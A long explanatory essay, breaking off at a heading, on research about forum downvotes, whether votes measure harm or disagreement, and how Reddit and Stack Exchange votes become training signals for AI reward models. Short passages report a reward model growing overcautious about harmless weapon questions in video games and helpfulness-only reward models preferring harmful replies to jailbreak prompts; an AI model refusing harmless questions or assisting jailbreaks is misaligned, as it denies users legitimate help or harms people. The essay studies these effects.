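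The researchers grouped the features into three styles. Deliberative comments give facts and structured arguments, civic comments appeal to a shared identity or call for a specific action, and demagogic comments rely on emotion, unsupported assertions and "us against them" rhetoric. They compared each subreddit before and after its change with a similar subreddit that had kept both arrows. This method, called difference in differences, removes the effects of events that influenced both subreddits, such as an election.

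| Change in the buttons | Subreddits | Deliberative and civic comments | Demagogic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downvote hidden, upvote kept | 7 | More | Fewer |
| Upvote then hidden too | 6 | Fewer | More |
| Both hidden at once | 2 | Fewer | More |

Hiding only the downvote button was associated with better discussion, the opposite of what we would expect if downvotes measured harm. Hiding both the upvote and downvote buttons was associated with worse discussion. One possible explanation is that upvotes encourage people to argue well while downvotes mostly annoy them, but the study didn't test any explanation.

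The changes were small in absolute terms. After r/politics hid its downvote button, unsupported arguments fell from 11% to 9% of comments, and comments with facts or structured arguments rose from 47% to 49%. These percentages don't include the study's adjustments for time and the subreddits' rules. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figure for unsupported arguments in r/politics, which is 5.8% when both buttons were available. That figure appears in a passage about subreddits that hid both buttons at once, but r/politics isn't one of the two subreddits listed there.

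The bigger problem is that moderators chose when to hide the buttons. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues argue that moderators did this because people were misusing the buttons or because they wanted a "safe space", not in response to the style of discussion. But members may misuse downvotes during a quarrel, and discussion might have improved anyway once it ended. Moderators who hide a button to make a subreddit friendlier may also start moderating more strictly in other ways. The researchers accounted for written rules against hate speech and trolling, but not for how strictly moderators enforced them. They call their results observational and don't claim causation.

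The study also measured style, not harm. Its training data for demagogic talk included the comment "You socialist guys sound like superior human beings," which is sarcastic but seems unlikely to hurt anyone. But the coders accepted relevant personal experience as a "fact-related argument", so a comment like "I took this dose for a month and felt great" could raise a forum's score for good discussion.

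*Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting*, an undated and anonymous draft, tested whether people who can't downvote write hostile comments instead. The researchers compared 209 subreddits that hid the button with 308 that didn't, and found 2% fewer comments where it was hidden. In 21 subreddits that they could follow before and after the change, comments per post fell by 24%. (One sentence in the draft calls this an increase, but the table shows a decrease.) Comments became slightly less negative and slightly less positive, and their overall tone stayed the same. The fall in positivity is doubtful because its test statistic is too small for the reported significance level.

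So readers did not noticeably make up for the missing button by writing angrier comments. According to Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues found that posts and replies increased and toxicity fell after a different forum removed downvoting. The two studies differ on how much people write, but neither found that discussion became nastier. Comments under women's YouTube videos didn't become nastier either after YouTube hid its dislike counts, although viewers could still press the dislike button.

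Yarosh pointed out that hiding the downvote button on Reddit doesn't stop everyone from downvoting. If the remaining voters were enough to keep bad comments at the bottom of the page, the Reddit studies would underestimate the effect of downvotes.

Researchers disagree about whether downvotes improve the behaviour of the people who receive them. *Research about online communities with upvotes and downvotes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the conclusion of Cheng and colleagues (2014) that authors who get negative feedback post more, write worse posts and rate other people more harshly. A commenter under the post, who hadn't read the paper, suspects that the effect varies between sites, because some keep downvoted comments just as visible as upvoted ones.

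A newer study of Reddit found that users who receive downvotes moderate their tone, and found no equivalent effect from positive feedback, according to the University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension*. The university presents the result as a way to reduce extreme rhetoric. That would reduce harm if the users had been threatening people or stirring up hatred. But downvotes might also lead a user who had argued for road charges in the car forum to argue more timidly, which would not reduce harm.

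## How the same people and views score in different communities

Researchers could test whether scores depend on the comment or the audience by posting identical comments in two communities and comparing the votes. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale. Researchers have instead compared how the same people, or people with the same politics, score in different communities. This is easier, but people may write differently in each place.

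### Clinton and Trump supporters in 2016

An, Kwak and colleagues (2019), in *Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces*, studied Reddit comments from a US presidential election year. The subreddits they studied included r/hillaryclinton, for supporters of Hillary Clinton, and r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump. Of the 6,872 people who posted at least ten comments in r/hillaryclinton, 321 had an average score below zero there. Of these, 103 had also posted in r/The_Donald, where their comments averaged a score of 7.5, compared with 2.0 for all comments there.

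There were far fewer cases in the other direction. In r/The_Donald, 430 of 67,034 active users had a negative average score, but only 16 of them had posted in r/hillaryclinton, where they averaged 2.7.

Readers of r/The_Donald liked many of the people whom readers of r/hillaryclinton rejected, so these people were probably not abusive everywhere they posted. But the two audiences were judging different comments. Someone could have taunted Clinton's supporters in one subreddit and posted friendly jokes in the other, and almost any audience might have preferred the jokes.

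An and colleagues used scores to identify each candidate's supporters, not to explain downvotes, and they took a negative average score as a sign that someone was not a supporter. The high scores in r/The_Donald seemed to confirm this, but those scores also came from votes, and the researchers had no independent evidence of anyone's politics. Both subreddits also banned people who criticised their candidate, so a downvote for criticising Clinton in r/hillaryclinton both expressed disagreement and enforced a norm.

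The subreddit r/politics had no such restriction, so it offers a better test. *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* (De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini, 2021) identified 27,012 Trump supporters and 4,206 Clinton supporters who posted there in 2016, mostly by checking which candidate's subreddits they had also posted in. Clinton supporters' comments scored much higher on average, although Trump supporters outnumbered them by more than six to one.

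The researchers attribute this to a liberal bias in r/politics as a whole. That is plausible, because the supporters they identified made up less than 7% of the 467,208 people An and colleagues counted as posting there that year. If most of the other readers were liberal, Trump supporters would have been in the same position as the 200 minority readers in the invented forum of 1,000, who got low scores even though no one was especially intolerant.

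Trump supporters might also have been ruder. De Francisci Morales and colleagues measured the sentiment of replies within and between the two camps on a scale from −1 to 1. Their figures imply an average of about 0.02 for Clinton supporters and 0.01 or less for Trump supporters. A difference this small probably doesn't explain a large gap in scores, although sentiment software misses sarcasm and doesn't measure the quality of an argument.

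The study plots the scores without giving the averages, so the size of the gap is unclear. Its labels are also rough, since someone who posted in r/The_Donald only to mock Trump would count as a supporter unless they had also posted in one of Clinton's subreddits. Such mistakes would tend to make the two camps look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the gap. Disagreement seems the best explanation for Trump supporters' lower scores in r/politics, but nobody compared the two camps' arguments.

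### What people in gun debates say

For *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues interviewed 20 Reddit users who post about US gun policy. Ten were liberals who favour stricter gun laws, four were liberals who support gun ownership, and six were conservatives who support it. Half of each group brought up downvotes as an obstacle to talking with the other side.

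One conservative said that the longer a discussion lasts, the more karma the dissenter loses, without persuading anybody. Because some subreddits require a minimum karma, karma lost in an argument about guns could stop someone from posting in an unrelated community. A liberal gun owner liked being able to show agreement without writing a reply, but objected that Reddit collapses a thread after too many downvotes. This person wanted "agree" and "disagree" buttons separate from the votes on whether a comment is off-topic or unproductive.

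A low score in a like-minded subreddit doesn't always come from its members, either. One participant who supported gun control was heavily downvoted in a subreddit that shared this view. According to the participant, an administrator there blamed bots that had been downvoting posts for about a year. Another participant blamed brigades of gun-rights activists. If they were right, a person's score can reflect the opinions of outsiders even in a community that shares the person's views.

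Interviewees on both sides expected to lose points for their opinions, but the interviews don't measure how often this happens. Participants also gave other reasons for avoiding opposing subreddits, such as hostile replies, so downvotes may not be what keeps most of them away.

### Camps and biases outside politics

Reddit doesn't publish who cast each vote, but the comment service Disqus gave this information to Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec for *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014). Their data covers 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four sites: CNN, the conservative news site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN, and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop.

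For comments with at least ten votes, the researchers looked at how the voters had voted on each other's comments in the previous 30 days. The voters divided most clearly into two camps when the votes on a comment were evenly split. Members of each camp upvoted each other and downvoted the other camp. This was true on all four sites, so gaming forums can have factions as well as political ones. Some of these voters may have been supporting friends or punishing rivals, regardless of what the comment said.

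There is also evidence that the author's gender affects votes. Freimane's YouTube study, for example, found that women got more dislikes than men for comparable videos, though not in Korea and Japan. Freimane also describes two studies by others that come closer to holding the content constant:

- Bohren and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, in which they assigned genders and reputations to accounts. Women with no track record were judged more harshly than men. After a series of positive evaluations, the bias reversed. Since the researchers chose the genders, differences in how men and women write can't explain the result.
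- Aguiar (2024) found that the public gave lower ratings to films with a female lead, mainly because of a mostly male group of unverified reviewers. Professional critics showed no such gap.

The second study compares audiences directly, but it uses star ratings of films, which are very different from comments. Similar vote data for racial, religious or sexual minorities seems to be missing. A gay man might get a lower score for mentioning his husband in one subreddit than in another, but none of these studies measured that.

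### Less hostile members of partisan subreddits

If votes tracked harm, the less hostile members of a community should score at least as well as everyone else. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (Efstratiou, 2024) provides a rough test, using data from four political subreddits from 2016 to 2019. It compares members who also took part in the debate subreddit ChangeMyView with members who didn't, matched on features such as how much they commented and when they started.

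According to Perspective, the comments of ChangeMyView participants were less likely to be toxic, insulting or profane in 9 of 12 comparisons. The participants also shared news from less one-sided sources. Yet their average scores were lower in all four subreddits:

| Home subreddit | ChangeMyView participants | Other members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 6.54 | 7.54 | −13% |
| r/Conservative | 9.38 | 9.62 | −2% |
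| r/SandersForPresident | 8.42 | 10.21 | −18% |
| r/ChapoTrapHouse (far left) | 12.25 | 13.29 | −8% |

(Efstratiou gives a maximum difference of 19% because the paper divides by the midpoint of the two averages.)

The difference in r/Conservative was statistically significant in only some of the tests, and the effects were small everywhere. Efstratiou thinks the gap comes largely from the most popular comments, which ChangeMyView participants were less likely to write. They also wrote less confidently and on somewhat different topics, so open-mindedness may not be why their comments scored lower.

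The study provides little evidence about downvotes in particular, because people counted as members only if their overall score in the subreddit was above 1, which left out anyone the community had clearly rejected. It also seems to be the most recent work comparing votes across political communities, but Reddit banned r/The_Donald and r/ChapoTrapHouse in 2020, and voting on the site may have changed since then.

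### When a community has good reason to downvote

The same comment can fairly score differently in different communities. Members of a history forum that expects sources have good reason to downvote a confident guess that would be fine under a film trailer. A group for bereaved parents might reasonably downvote a true but cold remark about survival rates that a statistics forum would welcome. In both cases, members may agree with every word and still downvote the comment because it breaks a standard that makes the forum useful to them. A single standard for all of Reddit would make both forums worse.

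In *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022), Reddit users said that small subreddits need fewer rules because members can keep order by voting and by telling people off. Subreddits with strict rules about staying on topic often have a companion whose name ends in "-jerk", where people post the jokes that the main one doesn't want. If a meme does badly in the main subreddit and well in its companion, the scores differ because it fits the companion better, not because it has become less harmful or easier to agree with.

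One participant, from a vintage audio subreddit, thought shared norms could replace formal rules in a small, "like-minded" group. But norms are also hardest to separate from opinions in a like-minded group. Members who all prefer valve amplifiers may come to see praise of digital ones as bad manners.

The best evidence on how much norms differ between subreddits comes from comment removals. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits. It distinguishes macro norms, shared by most of Reddit, from meso norms, shared by certain groups of subreddits, and micro norms, specific to individual subreddits.

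According to *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), the researchers found the macro norms by training a classifier on each subreddit's removals, then looking for comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers would remove. This is close to the ideal test because it applies many communities' standards to the same text, although the classifiers model moderators rather than voters.

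Several of the eight macro norms are clearly about harm, including those against misogynistic slurs and racist or homophobic hate speech. Others are less about harm, since moderators also removed criticism of moderators and, depending on the subreddit, political comments for or against Trump. According to the paper, such comments broke norms because they hurt the discussion, not necessarily because people everywhere found them abhorrent. The classifiers may also have detected the topic of Trump rather than the side a comment took.

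Some subreddits deliberately allow vulgar or sexualised comments that most others remove, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022). Local norms can also be worse than widely shared ones. Efstratiou cites a study in which the 1,000 most upvoted comments of 2017 in r/The_Donald contained substantially more extreme and hateful speech than less popular ones. Group norms can explain those scores, but then a high score shows only that a comment suited the group, which may have approved of the harm.

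Voters don't always uphold a community's official standards. The subreddit r/AskHistorians aims to provide accurate accounts of history. In interviews that Efstratiou cites, its moderators said that visitors mostly upvote comments that are appealing and fit their biases, while more accurate comments get fewer upvotes.

A larger study, *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026), compared written rules with what voters reward. It analysed 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, adjusting for the author's reputation, the timing and the community. Posts that invited a broad discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help. If 25% of the requests got a high score, about 32% of comparable discussion posts would. Clear writing helped nearly as much, and tentative wording hurt. Toxicity reduced the chance of a high score by only about 5%,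 from 25% to about 24%, for example.

The subreddits' written rules were mostly about civility and formatting, and none of those that Goyal and colleagues audited included guidance on the writing habits that voters rewarded. The rules don't conflict with the votes, since a community can forbid insults and also enjoy clear prose. Toxicity may have mattered so little because moderators had already deleted the worst posts.

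Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a score measures how well a post follows the rules. On the home-remedies forum, "I'm not certain, but that dose might be risky" breaks no rule and could prevent harm, but it might lose votes because its wording is tentative. The study covered high scores and awards for posts, so it is only indirect evidence about downvotes on comments.

### Downvoted users post more

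How people respond to downvotes could help show what the votes discourage. If it is their tone, people should repeat the same opinion more politely, but if it is the opinion itself, they should weaken it, drop it or leave.

Deolankar, Fong and Sriram (2026) used the best method for isolating the effect of downvotes. They followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days and collected nearly two million comments, according to PsyPost. Simply comparing downvoted users with others would be misleading, because people who enjoy arguing may both post more and get more downvotes.

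To get around this, the researchers used left-digit bias, the tendency to pay most attention to the first digit of a number. Suppose one user's karma falls from 101 to 99 and another's falls from 102 to 100. Both lose two points, but the first loss looks bigger because the leading digit changes. Whether someone is close enough to a round number to drop below it is largely luck, so if the first user then posts more than the second, the likely reason is that they noticed the loss.

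Users with the more noticeable loss were more likely to post again. Fong, one of the researchers, says they kept posting more until their karma recovered. They also continued to comment in the communities that had downvoted them and started commenting in new ones.

Other studies also found that downvotes don't usually silence people who are already active. In the Disqus data, Cheng and colleagues found that people posted about 30% more often after a poorly rated comment, 20% more often after a well-rated one, and 15% less often after a comment that got no votes. In *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation*, Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu found that reviewers on a restaurant site were more likely to stay if they got negative votes than if they got no feedback. In *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026) found that people wrote fewer reviews after a restaurant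 review platform disabled downvotes.

Reputation is a likely reason. On Stack Overflow, Shankar (2022) found that users reacted about twice as strongly to losing reputation as to gaining it, and that the difference was greatest among those with the most to lose. But users would want to win back points whether they were downvoted for a slur or for an unpopular view, so we can't infer from that motive why voters downvoted them.

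Efstratiou examined whether downvotes drive people out of ChangeMyView, using 10.1 million comments from 2018. Users were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to make their next comment in ChangeMyView after three downvoted comments in a row there than after three upvoted ones. This method can't count people who left Reddit altogether, since they made no next comment, and someone who posts three comments in ten minutes may not have seen any votes yet. Efstratiou also found that the effect of downvotes over longer periods was unclear.

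This seems to conflict with what people said about gun debates, but the studies cover different groups. Deolankar and colleagues, like Efstratiou, observed people who had posted and been downvoted, so their data exclude a gun owner who never posts in a gun-control subreddit for fear of losing karma. That fear isn't universal, though. In a survey experiment by Chen and Han, described in The Society Pages, the prospect of dislikes didn't deter women or men from contributing, although the prospect of deletion did deter women.

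### Whether their wording gets better or worse

Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that people write worse after negative feedback depends on how they measured quality. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, and used the prediction as their measure of quality. They paired users who had similar histories and had written comments of equal predicted quality, but where one user's comment had received much worse votes than the other's. Over the next three comments, predicted quality fell for the user with the worse votes and did not clearly change for the other.

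The weakness is that the model was trained on votes to predict quality. If CNN readers tend to downvote a certain opinion, words that express it will lower a comment's predicted quality. An author who responds to downvotes by defending that opinion more often would then appear to write worse, even if every comment was polite and well argued.

The researchers checked the model against paid raters, who judged 171 comments by whether a user would want to read them or whether they contributed to the discussion. The model's predictions explained 25% of the variation in these ratings, while the actual votes explained only 12%. The model is therefore a better guide to quality than the votes, but still a poor one. The study also defines bad votes broadly, as the lowest quarter of comments on each site, which on Breitbart includes comments with 95% upvotes.

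After someone's comment on CNN was rated poorly, the share of upvotes on their next comments in the same thread was 48 percentage points lower than a model predicted from the wording. Cheng and colleagues warn that a better model might shrink this gap. Still, the gap suggests that some readers were voting against the commenter, or against a side in an argument, rather than judging each new comment separately.

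Praise may work better than punishment. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) compared Reddit users who had received positive feedback with similar users who hadn't. The users who had received it went on to write posts that scored 57% higher, and moderators removed 2% fewer of their posts per day. Scores are another measure based on votes. Removals are more independent of votes, but the difference there was much smaller. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found no clear benefit from positive feedback.

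In *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, Markowitz and Taylor (2025) analysed 111 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives. They counted a message as hate speech if it contained any of 1,598 derogatory terms. When people's hateful comments got more upvotes than usual for them, a larger share of their comments tended to be hateful the following week. Downvotes on the same comments weakened this link.

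This would fit with downvotes discouraging harm, but the effects were very small, and the pattern was different for the next comment. The study also didn't assign votes at random. A word list doesn't distinguish a slur from a complaint about one, and it misses threats that contain no slur.

More encouragingly, Deolankar and colleagues found that when an intensely worded comment fell from a positive score to a negative one, its author tended to write less intensely the next time they mentioned the topic. The researchers compared these comments with others by the same user whose scores had fallen without changing sign, according to the University of Michigan. Google software identified the topics and measured how strongly people felt about them.

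This result doesn't use the left-digit method, so it is less certain than the one about posting. A comment that falls below zero probably differs from one that only drops from 9 to 7, and people are likely to follow their angriest comment with a calmer one anyway. The result also leaves out everyone who stopped mentioning the topic, which is the most obvious way to give in to pressure on an opinion.

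Even if downvotes do soften people's wording, that fits all three readings. Suppose readers of the car forum downvote "Every city needs road charges now, and only an idiot would disagree." The author could return to the topic in several ways:

| Next comment | Insult | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| "Every city needs road charges now." | Gone | Unchanged |
| "A few cities might try road charges, and only an idiot would rule them out." | Still there | Weaker |
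| "A few cities might want to try road charges." | Gone | Weaker |

Software might rate all three as less intense than the original. We would expect the first if the author took the downvotes as an objection to the insult. The second suggests pressure on the opinion itself. The third could be a response to either, or the author may have learned that people on this forum prefer understatement. The abstract, which Lewis (2026) reprints in *Selling Advice*, describes the softer wording as consistent with people protecting their reputation, a motive that could produce any of the three.

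To tell these apart, researchers would need to record an author's position and rudeness separately, before and after the downvotes. They would also need to include political subreddits, because Deolankar and colleagues don't know whether their findings hold for politics or religion. For dangerous advice, they would also need to measure how dangerous the advice is. A member of the home-remedies forum might replace "This dose is a miracle" with "This dose has helped me a bit", and the software would record a softer tone even though the dose was just as dangerous.

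## How votes become training signals for language models

Forum votes can affect people who have never visited the forum, because developers have turned forum scores into preference pairs for training reward models. Some developers also use ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots. In both cases, training treats the higher-rated response as better, whatever the voters were reacting to.

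### From two comments to a trained model

In the invented forum of 1,000 readers, an insulting comment stating the majority view scored +40, and a civil comment stating the minority view scored −20. Suppose this is the car forum, and both comments answer the question "Should our city charge drivers to enter the centre?"

- Comment A, at +40: "No, it's a tax grab, and only an idiot would want it."
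- Comment B, at −20: "Yes, because fewer cars would mean shorter queues for people who have to drive."

Suppose two comments answer the same question and each has 40 downvotes, but comment A has 80 upvotes and comment B has 20. A developer can turn them into a preference pair by using the question as the prompt and labelling A as the better response. The label records only which comment scored higher, so a pair with scores of +3 and +2 would get the same label. It also doesn't record that A's lead came entirely from upvotes.

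The developer then trains a reward model on many such pairs. The model assigns rewards r_A and r_B to the two comments and predicts that people prefer A with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, which applies the logistic function to the difference between the rewards. When A is the labelled winner, the developer adjusts the model to minimise the penalty −ln P. Suppose the model initially favours the civil comment, with r_A = −1 and r_B = +1. Then P is only 12%, and the penalty is 2.1. Training raises r_A and lowers r_B by amounts proportional to 1 − P, or 0.88. If the rewards swap places, P is 88%, the penalty is 0.13, and the pair has little further effect on training.

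A reward model learns almost nothing from a single pair of responses. Over millions of pairs, it learns whatever the higher-voted responses tend to have in common, which could be accuracy, length, a confident tone or an opinion. If most of its pairs about road charges come from forums where users downvote arguments for the charges, a response that argues for them will get a lower reward.

When developers then train the language model to get high rewards, they usually subtract a penalty if it drifts too far from its original behaviour. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also describes a simpler method, best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Either way, a model trained only on this forum's votes would produce more answers like A.

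After training a reward model on forum votes, developers usually train it on other human judgements, which may undo much of what it learned from the votes.

### Anthropic's early use of forum votes

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic worked towards an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Because careful human feedback was expensive, they first trained reward models on public data, including votes, and then fine-tuned them on much smaller sets of specific judgements.

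The public data included 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million pairs of comments from Reddit, and 1.4 million pairs of texts from Wikipedia, where the "worse" text was an edit that someone had reverted as suspected vandalism. For Reddit, the researchers took two comments from the same post and labelled the one with more upvotes "better". They removed deleted comments and used only subreddits they considered high-quality, such as r/AskHistorians, r/changemyview and r/personalfinance. This probably kept out a lot of abuse, but it also left few examples from which a model could learn that abuse is bad.

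"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (Askell et al., 2021) scored each Stack Exchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the asker had accepted it. An unaccepted answer with 7 upvotes scored 3, and one with 100 scored 7. Any answer with a negative vote total scored −1, so an answer at −2 received the same score as one at −40.

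The models did better when the researchers turned each ranking into two labels. If A ranked above B, the reward model learned to score A higher with "good" in front of it than with "bad", and to do the reverse for B. This raised accuracy on later tasks by about 5 percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and by about 2 after 5,000. The researchers suspect that models often have to unlearn a ranking based on votes because later tasks rank things differently. But the change makes the problem with the car forum more obvious, since the model would now learn to label a polite argument for road charges "bad".

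Askell and colleagues found that training on votes made fine-tuning more efficient. They measured this on comparisons of summaries, a test of common sense called HellaSwag, and five sets of questions about ethics. The ethics questions come closest to harm, because some ask whether an action is morally acceptable. But a model can recognise that poisoning a neighbour is wrong and still explain how to do it. The paper's tests for harmful behaviour measured the effect of a long prompt full of example conversations, not the effect of votes. Its results therefore don't show that training on votes makes a model less harmful.

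### The Stanford dataset

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset makes votes easy for other developers to use. It contains 385,000 preferences between Reddit comments in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. Each example pairs a post that asks a question or gives an instruction with two top-level comments.

The dataset is designed to correct for the advantage that early comments have, according to its documentation on DagsHub. It treats a comment as preferred if it was posted later than the other comment in the pair and still got the higher score. If a cooking tip posted at noon has 50 points and one posted at nine in the morning has 20, the noon tip's lead can't be due to having more time. If the morning tip had the 50 points, the pair would be ambiguous because the extra time might explain its lead.

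This removes one source of error, but it doesn't deal with herding or the size of each camp. In the car forum, comment A would still beat comment B if A were posted second. The rule also can't correct for differences in how prominently the site displayed the two comments after both were posted.

Stanford says the preferences in its dataset are meant to reflect which response is more helpful. Its creators advise against using the data to reduce harm because they didn't design it to include the toxic content a model would need to learn from. Both comments in a pair must also have a score of at least 2, which excludes comments with negative scores. A reward model trained on this data learns to distinguish more popular comments from less popular ones, and learns about downvotes only indirectly.

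### Did votes make models less harmful?

The best direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked on Alibaba's Qwen models. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, then tested them on safety and other abilities.

The researchers chose Stack Exchange after comparing it with Reddit and Quora, using 800,000 pairs from each. On a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored 76.7%, compared with 66.1% for Quora and 59.5% for Reddit. Perhaps Stack Exchange users more often vote on whether an answer works, while Reddit users also vote for jokes and opinions. Surprisingly, pairs whose votes differed by one or two points were about as useful as pairs that differed by 11 or more.

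The researchers then fine-tuned reward models on three sets of human or AI judgements, with and without the earlier training on votes. The table shows how accurately the models chose the more harmless of two responses, after adjusting for length and formatting.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B model, without votes | 7B model, with votes | 72B model, without votes | 72B model, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
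| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) | 72.7% | 74.0% | 69.4% | 70.3% |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000 pairs) | 69.7% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 68.4% |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000 pairs) | 62.9% | 63.8% | 60.5% | 60.0% |

The measured gain in harmlessness was only about one percentage point for the smaller model and was not consistent for the larger one. Gains elsewhere were often much bigger. With HelpSteer2, for example, votes raised the 72B model's accuracy on a set of coding problems from 60.8% to 69.3%. GPT-4 supplied most of the harmlessness labels, with some human checking, so the harmlessness figures also depend on how GPT-4 classified harm.

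Before fine-tuning, the largest model did worse on the harmlessness test when trained on more vote data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming too cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as ones about weapons in a video game. Its handling of harmful requests improved and then levelled off. Votes on programming and mathematics answers helped with these requests, possibly because the model also learned from them to recognise careful answers.

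Votes about helpfulness can instead favour harmful responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell tested this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), using paid raters' judgements of chatbot responses, half about which response was more helpful and half about which was more harmless. They trained three reward models and gave each one pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

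| Judgements used for training | Harmful response got the higher reward | Accuracy at picking the more helpful response to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on helpfulness judgements did no better than chance at avoiding the harmful response. Those judgements came from raters, not forum votes, but the result is a good reason to doubt that a helpfulness dataset like Stanford's will teach harmlessness by itself. The outcome depended heavily on what the raters were asked to judge, and forum voters aren't asked to judge harm.

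### Learning what a community accepts

In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) found a way to train on a community's reactions without using pairs of scores. They assume that a community would prefer responses that resemble what it usually accepts.

The method first converts every response into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For a new post h in community c, it finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and collects the responses to them. It then scores a candidate response x by how close it is to those responses:

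log p(x | h, c) ∝ log [ (1/|B(h)|) Σ K(x, x_j) ],

where the sum runs over the responses x_j in the neighbourhood B(h). K is close to 1 when two responses are nearly identical and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. In its usual form, K = e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance and σ sets how quickly closeness fades.

For example, with σ = 1 and three neighbours, a candidate at distances 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from them has an average closeness of 0.79, while a candidate at distances 2, 2 and 2.5 has an average of 0.10. The method labels the first candidate "preferred" and the second "rejected", then trains a language model on the pair in the usual way.

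Gerard and Volkova tested the assumption on the Stanford dataset, where votes determine which response counts as correct. They measured how often voters preferred the response with the higher density, and compared this with the accuracy of a reward model trained on labelled pairs.

| Subreddit | Density method | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/askhr | 0.71 | 0.75 |
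| r/asksciencefiction | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/changemyview | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/askbaking | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Guessing would score 0.50. The density method does surprisingly well for a method that uses no labels, especially in r/askhistorians, though that test had only 164 pairs. It tended to do better when the vote gap was larger.

But the pool of earlier responses in this test included both the winners and the losers of past votes. The method therefore measured how typical a response was, and typical responses won more often than not. This puts unusual opinions at a disadvantage. In the car forum, a civil argument for road charges would get a low density partly because few members write one. The test also used the votes as the correct answers, so it can't show whether density has anything to do with harm.

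The researchers then applied the method where no labelled pairs existed, including eating-disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums. They prepared the data with clinical experts. They treated upvotes and depth of discussion on Reddit, and replies and retweets on Twitter, as signs of acceptance, although a reply may be an objection. Language models, first checked against human experts on 200 examples, then compared responses for relevance and for authenticity, meaning how well they matched the community's tone and way of speaking. In the eating-disorder communities, these judges chose the new model's responses over an unadapted model's in 72 to 76% of comparisons.

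Neither criterion measured whether a response would help or hurt the reader. Suppose a forum's members admire extreme fasting. A warm reply encouraging someone to fast for another day would fit in, and might put them in hospital. A reply telling them to see a doctor would look out of place, so the method would label it "rejected". In a recovery forum, the same method would probably favour the advice to see a doctor. The method follows each forum's norms, but only the recovery forum's norms would make the model safer. The harm can occur without anyone in the fasting forum being rude or even disagreeing.

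Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent", because it reflects the people with the most power to take part. People who only read, or who have left, don't contribute to it. The method also reproduces harmful norms and misinformation, and organised groups could manipulate it. The researchers therefore advise against using it to align models in general, and say that communities with harmful norms still need explicit human supervision.

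### Can models recognise what a community values?

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict which comments a particular subreddit will approve of. Their benchmark contains 75,000 comments written in 2016 and 2017 across 15 subreddits. Half scored in the top 5% of their subreddit and half in the bottom 70%.

The main measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, so random guessing gives 0.50. GPT-4o had the best result of any prompted model, 0.62, when given the subreddit's description and the comment being replied to. A much smaller model, trained separately on each subreddit, averaged 0.74. Without examples or extra context, prompted models missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued, including many with in-jokes, casual humour or direct personal experience.

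Newer models may do better, since GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini were well behind the best models by late 2026, but asking the models to reason step by step didn't consistently help. This makes sense if a community's taste depends partly on local knowledge that nobody could work out from the text alone.

A simple baseline predicted that the less toxic of two comments, as rated by the classifier Detoxify, would have the higher score. It was right about 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This suggests that a reward model trained to predict high scores wouldn't learn to avoid toxic language as a side effect. It doesn't show that Reddit users prefer toxic comments, because the difference from chance was small and varied between subreddits.

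Goyal and colleagues suggest that models like theirs could serve as reward models for training chatbots to suit particular communities. Their data is limited if the aim is to avoid harm, because it excludes removed comments, which probably include many of the worst. Most comments in the lower group were also not downvoted at all, since a comment can fall outside the top 30% just because few people noticed it.

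### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down from chatbot users

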